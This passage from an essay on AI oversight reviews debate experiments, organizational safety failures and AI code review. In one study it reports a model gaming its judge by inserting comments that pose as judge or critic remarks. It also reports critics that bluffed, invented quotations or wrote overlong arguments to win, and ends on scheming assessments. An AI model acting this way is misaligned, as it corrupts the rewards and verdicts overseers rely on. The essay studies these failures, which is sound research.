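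Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, with a reported p-value of 1.0. The p-value is for a test of whether 52 correct answers out of 89 is more than guessing would produce, corrected for the many other tests in the study. The test doesn't compare accuracy before and after the debate, since people answered different questions each time. By this strict standard, the data don't rule out guessing, but they also don't show that the debate had no effect. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.14, which is still weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy after the debate is 49% to 67%, so the true figure could be anywhere from no better than guessing to substantially better.

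Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers, partly because people did about as well on related questions as on the ones the AI systems had debated. But that comparison is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in one direction and 13 in the other, so a study of this size could easily miss a large loss.

Even clear evidence of transfer might not show understanding. The whole gain came from people who started with the false general belief, who went from 31.3% to 47.9%, while the others slipped from 73.2% to 70.7%. A reader who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners carried paying passengers can work out that the accident in 2000 probably involved one, but she may still not understand why the American ban mattered. A what-if test could check this by asking her what would have happened to the airliners' business if the United States had allowed the flights, but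 nobody has yet given judges that kind of test after a debate.

### When the judge is another model

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer a model gives during training, so developers often use a weaker model as the judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, most of these models gained little from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could help them only a little. When the researchers instructed the judges to hold particular beliefs about each topic, half of which were false, two of the five commercial models improved significantly with debate, by 7 and 10 points.

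In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at what the judge does with a debate. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge labeled it correct or incorrect. Developers could use such labels as rewards in training, but the study measured only their accuracy, using a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the model that had solved the problem. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

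In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Reviewers found that these judges had worked through the problem themselves in at least 78% of their correct verdicts. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge, and its presence seemed to make the judge do less of its own reasoning. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. It summarized the critic's claims instead of checking them. With only five pairs, it's hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the weak critic and how much to a judge that accepted claims too easily.

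Two other results suggest that these judges were mostly relying on the critic's ability. Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In theory, those extra rounds let a judge settle a question she couldn't settle from a single objection. This experiment doesn't support that part of the theory, at least for tasks where a judge can check an objection directly.

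### Training on the judge's verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style math problems. The model received a reward when the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rated its final answer correct.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It began inserting comments made to look like remarks from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

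With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy then held up instead of falling, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers wouldn't know when to stop training on a task where nobody has the true answers.

The debates were less impressive than the results. The critic learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped, which was useful, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Letting the first model reply restored much of the lost accuracy, though its replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think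 that critics will learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the model's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge.

Kenton and colleagues ran a test that resembles the problem of the physicist who can't explain her intuition. They trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to label solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when that was its task, but it improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the truth. The critic could therefore learn which solutions were wrong without the judge necessarily seeing that they were wrong.

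The problem probably gets worse as the gap between the debaters and the judge widens. Engels and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Elasky and colleagues, had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a backdoor in code, and a war game. They rated players on the Elo scale, as in chess. At the same rating gap, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games they succeeded less often as the system they oversaw got stronger.

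### When a verdict is enough

Some researchers have hoped that debate would give people more than a verdict. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, the process will end with a human who "fully understood why that answer is correct". But a judge who follows one line of argument to its last claim fully understands only that claim.

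A defender of debate can reply that the judge doesn't need to understand the answer. Kenton and colleagues never updated the judge in their experiment, so its understanding of mathematics didn't change. The model trained on its verdicts still got better at mathematics, because the verdicts were right often enough. Similarly, someone who takes a dispute to court wants the correct ruling, and may not care whether the jurors could explain the engineering evidence a week later.

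I think this reply is right when four conditions hold. First, people have tested the debates on similar cases with known answers, so they know how often the verdicts are wrong. Second, the debaters are matched well enough that neither can regularly fool the judge. Third, an occasional wrong verdict is tolerable, as in training, where one bad reward among thousands does little harm. Fourth, nobody will need the reasons behind the verdict later.

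The last condition often fails outside training. A right answer can also rest on bad reasoning, and the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was told to rule only on the final answer. This doesn't harm a student who needs only the numerical answer, but a hospital that approves pump software for the wrong reasons may discover the problem when it switches to a drug with a different dosing schedule, because it can't tell from the old debate whether the approval still applies.

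The hospital could hold a new debate about the new drug. A judge who can call on the debaters can get an answer to each what-if question as it comes up. She may do nearly as well as someone who understands the pump, as long as somebody thinks of the question.

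## How have serious flaws passed through divided review in organizations?

The experiments described so far lasted hours or weeks, and a missed flaw hurt nobody. Companies and governments divide up reviews that last for years, and when one fails badly, an official inquiry may spend months working out who knew what. Inquiries into an airliner, a military aircraft and a car each found that many qualified people had let through a dangerous interaction between parts. The cases differ in whether those people failed to understand the danger or had reasons not to look.

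### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011, facing a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) explains that this changed how the plane handled when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. In a tight high-speed turn that regulators require as a test, pilots felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly.

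Boeing's remedy was software called MCAS. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing later found in flight tests that the plane also behaved unacceptably when flying slowly and close to a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The chair of the panel that wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the panel, which had members from NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

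MCAS read only one sensor at a time, although every plane had two. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight indicated a dangerously high angle of attack, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight with 157 people aboard. FAA (2021) lists MCAS's ability to reset and repeat its command as a separate safety issue from its reliance on a single sensor. The infusion pump similarly repeated a command when its clock went back.

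Several groups each knew part of this. Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS had changed, but the company didn't consistently update its safety assessments to match. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House committee, Boeing never told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about this test. Boeing's analysis assumed that a pilot would recognize the problem in one second and react within three more. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should easily overcome. The panel could find no studies to support those reaction times. The FAA had written them for test pilots, who know which failure is coming.

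The FAA had authorized Boeing employees to grant many approvals on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's own staff had heard about MCAS only in fragments, in groups that had little contact with one another. The board that judged pilot training had incomplete knowledge of MCAS because someone had removed it from the draft manual. Nobody tested how crews would cope with an MCAS failure, because MCAS had not been marked as needing that kind of test.

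There were people responsible for the software, the manual and the approvals, but nobody was responsible for working out how a bad sensor, a repeating command and a surprised crew would interact. The certification documents contained no assessment of MCAS as one complete function. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

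The rules encouraged divided review. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must reassess only the changed parts and the areas they affect. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects. Boeing also multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plane would be in a particular range of flight conditions. This meant MCAS could have a failure rate as high as one in ten thousand and still meet a limit of one in ten million. The one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance that the panel thought was meant for choosing test flights.

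A failure of understanding explains only part of this. In 2013 a Boeing employee warned in a meeting summary that if the company emphasized MCAS as new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, saying the system operated only far outside normal flight. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the employees who approved work for the FAA. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and described it as new. Democratic staff wrote the House report, which is harsher than the panel's.

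The House committee concluded that even Boeing's chief project engineer for the plane approved MCAS without fully understanding it. But the FAA's ignorance came at least partly from Boeing's incentives. Boeing wanted to avoid extra pilot training, so it had a reason to present MCAS as a small extension of an existing function.

### The RAF Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry. Its report, the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refueling and reached a hot-air duct.

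The danger built up over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969, its successor company added a second in about 1979, and in about 1989 the aircraft received permanent equipment for refueling in the air. Fuel could then leak onto pipes at 400 degrees, in a bay with no fire suppression system.

Between 2001 and 2005, three organizations worked on a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is supposed to identify the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and show how its operators control them. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's summary of what each did:

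| Organization | Its job | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the contractor | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified", and didn't tell the others how many |
| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Check BAE's work | Signed it off without reading any of BAE's reports |
| The defense ministry's Nimrod team | Manage the work and deal with the remaining hazards | Signed it off without reading the reports carefully, then rated the fire hazard "tolerable" |

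Unlike the three pump reviewers, these organizations had listed the interaction, as hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct. Engineers have a standard technique for finding such hazards. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* explains that many methods examine only what each system does, so engineers also need a method that examines unrelated systems placed close together. Reviewers who go through an aircraft bay by bay are more likely to notice a fuel pipe next to a hot duct than reviewers who examine the fuel system and then the air system.

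In the Nimrod safety case, BAE had left hazard H73 open and unclassified, but at the handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the job was finished. The ministry's team could think that BAE had assessed the hazards and that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had checked them. QinetiQ's representative arrived badly briefed and asked no intelligent questions. The judge Haddon-Cave recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

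The engineers and aircrew who worked with the Nimrods every day took no part in the safety case, and few people at their base knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also complains that audits of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process, which is weak evidence that the aircraft is safe.

Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety, but the aircraft had carried its permanent refueling equipment for only about half that time. A duct on another Nimrod had also ruptured in November 2004, while the safety case was still under way.

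This was mostly a failure of honesty and effort. A reader with no engineering training could have seen that H73 was still open. The inquiry found that BAE had deliberately concealed how many hazards it had left unresolved. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologized. At the ministry, the inquiry blamed years of reorganization and a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. The Nimrod Review describes managers facing growing demands with shrinking resources, despite a 1998 warning about this conflict.

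Understanding still mattered at one point, when the ministry's team rated H73 "tolerable". That rating was an engineering judgment, and someone who understood how fuel could reach the duct would have been much less likely to make it.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In some small General Motors cars, a heavy bunch of keys or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the airbags stopped working because they deployed only when the switch was in "run".

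GM took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million cars with faulty ignition switches, and by its own count at least 13 people had died. It hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate the delay. Valukas concluded that the engineers assigned to fix the problem did not understand "one of the most fundamental consequences of the switch failing" (quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*). They knew the cars stalled, but not that this kind of stall turned off the airbags. Elsewhere in the company, investigators were looking at crashes in which the airbags had failed.

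*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a General Motors committee that brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle because they were "supposed to be able to recognize" when a problem in one part affected another. The committee considered the switch but missed its connection to the airbags. Bringing the right specialists together, as the hospital did in the version of the pump case that ends well, evidently does not guarantee that one of them will ask the right question.

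GM decided not to call the stalls a safety issue, and MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that this reduced the urgency of fixing them. The decision also left people looking for a cheap way to stop customers complaining, so they had little reason to ask what else lost power when a car stalled.

The records were also misleading. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch without giving it a new part number. Investigators who later compared older and newer cars had no sign that the part had changed, so they struggled to explain why the older ones were worse.

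The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also had both halves of the answer. It had received GM's bulletin about the switch in 2005, according to The Truth About Cars' *Why Isn't NHTSA Sharing The Blame With GM?* (2014). In 2007 some of its staff noticed an unusual pattern of airbag failures and proposed an investigation, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. The Safety Record's *GM and NHTSA's "Magic Formula"* reports that a panel saw no clear trend and declined to investigate.

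A missing connection explains more of this case than of the other two, but not all of it. Valukas also described the "GM salute", in which employees crossed their arms and pointed at other people, and the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody then carried out. Both are ways of avoiding responsibility. The engineers also didn't need to know about the airbags to treat stalling as a safety problem, because a car that stalls on a highway is dangerous with or without airbags.

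Critics doubted that the ignorance was as deep as Valukas said. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused him of leaving out material showing that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect, and called his report a corporate defense. Valukas chaired a law firm that worked for General Motors, which makes the complaint somewhat more credible. General Motors said in a press release, *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014), that he had found no conspiracy or cover-up. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the company agreed to pay $35 million for failing to report the defect within five working days, which suggests that it was slow to act even after it knew.

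Cost doesn't obviously explain the delay. General Motors' internal slide *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014) put the cost of recalling 709,741 cars at $14.2 million to $37.7 million, or $20 to $53 a car.

### How organizations hide things from themselves

In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. Rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, and seven people died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan finds that engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and judged it acceptable each time, until damage came to seem normal. She calls this the normalization of deviance and rejects the idea that managers knowingly broke the rules. Haddon-Cave uses the same term for the Nimrod's old fuel leaks.

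She also describes what she calls structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure keeps information from people who need it without anyone deciding to hide it. Specialists write for other specialists. Reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, and the people at the top receive far more paper than they can read, so they rely on other people's conclusions. Regulators depend on information from the organizations they regulate.

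The FAA's experience with MCAS fits this description well. The description also makes sense of Boeing's defense, because Boeing could have mentioned MCAS many times to many people without any of them understanding what it had become. But structural secrecy can also hide deliberate secrecy. A company that wants a change to attract little attention may not have to lie. It can tell each group only the part that concerns that group, so that none of them learns about the whole change.

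Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had earlier read dozens of official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that most disasters have a long incubation period, during which warning signs accumulate in different places and nobody puts them together. One of his cases was a 1968 collision at Hixon, in the English Midlands, where an express train hit a road transporter that was slowly carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic crossing, killing 11 people. The railway knew that a train would arrive about 24 seconds after the warning lights came on, while the haulage company knew that its transporter needed about a minute to get across.

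Logicians call this distributed knowledge, and groups in laboratory experiments fail to share such facts even when sitting together. Turner adds that people can be so busy with a problem they have already defined that they miss a worse one behind it. The General Motors engineers, for example, worked for years on customers' annoyance at stalling.

Neither theory explains the Nimrod case very well. Information about H73 was somewhat scattered, but QinetiQ and the ministry already had reports that contained it.

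### When more checkers check less

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, offers an explanation that fits better. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) asks whether adding guards to nuclear sites makes them safer. Engineers add backups on the assumption that they fail independently. If so, three checkers who each miss 10% of faults will all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). But a guard who knows that others are watching may watch less carefully, which Sagan calls social shirking.

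Extra checkers can reduce the number of missed faults even if each checker becomes much less careful. If one careful checker misses 10% of faults, three independent checkers who each miss 46% do about as well together (0.46³ ≈ 0.10). They do better if each misses less than that and worse if each misses more; at 60% each, they miss 22% together. QinetiQ read none of the reports, so it would have missed practically any fault in them, and its signature may have made matters worse by reassuring the ministry.

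Sagan describes two more ways backups can protect less than expected. They can share a weakness, as when three reviewers all work from one summary that omits the fault. The extra protection can also tempt people to take greater risks. Making each checker more careful won't solve either problem.

The ministry's team behaved as these arguments predict, but the inquiry can't show that the team would have read the reports if QinetiQ hadn't been there. The team's budget was shrinking and its staff were convinced that the aircraft was safe, so it might have skimmed them anyway.

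### Crews that act with the whole in mind

Some organizations divide dangerous work among many people and rarely have serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations and often cite aircraft carriers, where young sailors launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts, in *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993), argue that carrier crews succeed because each person pictures how their job fits into the whole operation and adjusts their work accordingly. They call this heedful interrelating.

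For example, a sailor may have to set the arresting gear, which stops a landing plane, for that plane's weight. He could just enter the number he hears. If he acts heedfully, he also thinks about the pilot relying on it, and speaks up if the approaching plane looks too big for that setting. To do this, he needs to know what his part is for and who will be affected if it is wrong, but he doesn't need to understand the whole ship. The clock reviewer in the pump case didn't know what the clock was for or who would be affected if it was wrong.

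Aircraft carriers also make it easy to act on a doubt. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt flight operations, and must do so if something looks dangerous. By contrast, the panel on the 737 MAX had to recommend that Boeing employees who gave approvals be able to talk openly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

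It isn't clear how much of this would apply to a safety case. A carrier crew can see the deck, practices the same operation many times a day, and knows within seconds whether a landing went well. The people reviewing the Nimrod worked on documents in separate offices, and the fire came more than a year after they finished.

Divided review outside the navy usually works too, or at least coincides with very good results. The chair of the 737 MAX panel notes that airliners had only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. The process that certified those planes also relied heavily on specialists and delegated approvals.

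A list of disasters is a biased sample because it leaves out the projects that didn't fail. Suppose 90% of large engineering projects divide review among groups that seldom talk. About 90% of disasters will then involve such groups, even if the arrangement does no harm. To show that it is harmful, researchers would have to compare projects that failed with similar ones that didn't, and inquiries don't do this. Investigators also know the outcome. H73 stands out now because it killed people, but in 2004 it was one open hazard among many.

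Studies of successful organizations also chose their cases by outcome, since researchers picked aircraft carriers because they were already known to be safe. A good safety record can also owe a lot to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental nuclear war, and found a surprising number of close calls.

These cases show that particular failures are possible even when staff are qualified and a great deal is at stake. An approval can stay in force after the version it covered has been replaced, and a committee set up specifically to spot interactions can miss one. The cases can't be used to estimate how often an AI oversight pipeline will fail.

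### Would AI reviewers have caught these flaws?

The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the 737 MAX. At two minutes a page, one person would need 20,000 hours to read them, or about ten working years. AI reviewers could divide up the pages and finish quickly, and a single model could consider far more of them at once than any FAA engineer could. They also wouldn't skip reports because they were tired or distracted.

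That would probably have been enough for the Nimrod, where a simple search for open hazards would have found H73. It might well have helped with MCAS, because a pipeline can repeat every review whenever the design changes, which is too expensive with human reviewers. An AI that had read both the switch reports and the airbag specifications at General Motors would have had a good chance of connecting them, especially if someone had asked it what else happens when a car stalls.

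But reading more helps only if someone has recorded the relevant information accurately and handed it over. The FAA's files didn't contain the ten-second simulator test. The General Motors records showed one part number for two different switches, so an AI would have been as likely to be misled as the human investigators were. The mechanics who maintained the Nimrods knew things that weren't in any safety document, and someone would have had to ask them.

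Using copies of one model as reviewers is an extreme form of Sagan's problem of shared weakness. The copies tend to miss the same faults, just as they repeated the same mistakes in the puzzle experiments, so adding more of them helps less than one might expect. A thousand people would probably differ more in what they overlook.

AI reviewers may also shirk, in a sense. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model did much less of its own checking when a critic had already given an opinion. To remedy this, a designer can let each reviewer work without knowing that any others exist, an option the defense ministry lacked.

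The comparison is least reassuring on incentives. An AI reviewer has no career to protect, but the company that runs it still has deadlines and costs, and may be free to choose the model and write its instructions. The company can also resubmit a product until it is approved. If a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous product 5% of the time, and attempts are independent, a company that submits the product 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95²⁰). A human reviewer who had already said no would remember, and might call the regulator. Unless the pipeline records every refusal in a log the company can't delete, someone looking at the final approval can't know about the other 19 attempts.

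## Do the people who approve AI-written work understand it?

AI laboratories and software firms already use AI reviewers on their own code. Programmers submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that someone else reviews before they become part of the shared program. Until recently, one person wrote the change and another read it. Now an AI agent often writes it, another AI system checks it, and a person may do no more than approve it. Researchers have begun to measure what the people in this process do and know.

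### How the laboratories review code

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025. An automated Claude reviewer examines every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar statements from OpenAI, which puts AI's share of its new code at 80%, and Google, which puts it at 75% and says engineers approve that code.

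People increasingly manage this work by exception, looking closely only when something seems wrong. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, described steps in adopting AI. At the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". He said Anthropic was on the third step and moving toward the fourth. Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all of that without understanding the result.

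Some of the people involved say they don't understand the AI-written work. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. A colleague who posts under the name roon said that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of OpenAI's Astra model to read what another has produced. Bodkin and colleagues quote these remarks in support of a proposal, so they don't show how common the experience is. No leading laboratory publishes a measure of how well its staff understand such work.

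### A firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. Ten months later, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes, and the company labeled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI and can't say how much of the rest was due to AI.

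The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The way it reviewed changes shifted as follows:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

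These percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now makes about 310. People comment on more changes than before, about 65 of the 310 compared with about 39 of the 100, but the number of changes that no person reviews has grown from about 11 to about 99.

Quality didn't visibly decline. The share of changes that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code than a new feature. Reviewers also don't seem to have approved AI-written changes without scrutiny. Compared with similar changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

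He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and warn that their measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. Nobody would have reverted the infusion pump's clock code before a patient received a double dose, and perhaps not even then, because the clock worked as specified. The flat revert rate is some evidence that the code was mostly correct. It is very little evidence that the people approving the code understood it, because the rate would have been the same with reviewers who understood nothing if the AI's code was good. An approval without comment is just as ambiguous, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

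### What AI help does to learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Afterward, everyone took a quiz without AI to measure how well they understood Trio's concepts and could read code and find errors.

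The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Those with AI finished about two minutes faster, which could be chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time and nobody with AI did. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code most needs.

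How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
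| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. Even so, the people who kept asking the AI to check their work were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz. They worked roughly like a person in a review chain who passes problems from one AI system to another.

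The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people who were learning something new. An engineer with ten years' experience of a program may lose much less understanding by letting AI extend it. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents than with chat assistants, because people using agents don't have to stop and think about what to ask.

One study counted what developers produced and the other tested what they had learned, so the two don't conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general gap in the evidence, since controlled trials can measure learning only on a small scale and records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they learn. So nobody knows whether the 802 developers understand their company's software less well than they did in 2024. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing AI weakens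 the abilities that oversight requires. Shen and Tamkin's result makes that plausible for newcomers, who might never acquire those abilities.

### When adding a person helps

A person who doesn't fully understand an AI's work might still catch some of its mistakes. Xu and colleagues, who ran the experiment with split-up questions described earlier, also tested this more directly. They asked GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions about science, facts, long texts and deception, then combined the answers, mostly by using the AI's answer unless its confidence was low.

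On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best combination of the two was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone, which could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Using the people's answers on exactly those questions could have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong, and on the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

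Adding people helped most on questions where the AI was least confident. On 122 such questions, the combined answers were better than the people's or the AI's alone when the researchers analyzed each person's answers separately, but the advantage was unclear when they used majority votes. People also did about as well as the AI at spotting hidden agendas in messages, though they detected manipulation while the AI detected technical threats.

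Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, raised their accuracy on the 122 questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of this gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. An overseer is there to catch the AI's wrong answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests, as one remedy, letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's output, so that they can form their own view first.

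The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have added much more. But GPT-5-mini is far weaker than the best current models, which probably make fewer mistakes for people to catch on questions like these.

Specialists seem to notice different things from AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer and 20.9% for two AI reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct.

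A journal would therefore lose very little variety by replacing one of its human reviewers with an AI, but a lot by replacing all of them. Three AI reviewers together made only about half of the specific criticisms that the human reviewers made. Overlapping criticisms make it risky to treat several AI reviews as independent, though they don't prove that the reviewers share blind spots, because two good reviewers will both report an obvious mistake.

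### Two reviews with one mistake

Treating reviews as independent is especially dangerous when people use them to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine a company whose AI agents do most of its safety research. The company combines the results into an overall estimate of the probability that its next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). The researchers argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are honest.

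One reason is that some subtasks need judgments on which experts disagree. Suppose an experiment shows that a test exposes scheming in a small model that researchers have deliberately trained to scheme. Somebody then has to decide how far this result applies to a much larger model that might have learned to scheme by itself. Any assessment that relies on the experiment depends on that judgment being right. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such misjudgments, but here the company might discover its mistake only by releasing a dangerous model.

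The other reason is that correct pieces of research can share a weakness. The researchers imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

As a smaller example, suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming, and orders two reviews. One reviewer reads the model's answers to test questions, and the other examines the model's internal activity while it answers. Each method misses 10% of scheming models and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. Both reviewers clear the model.

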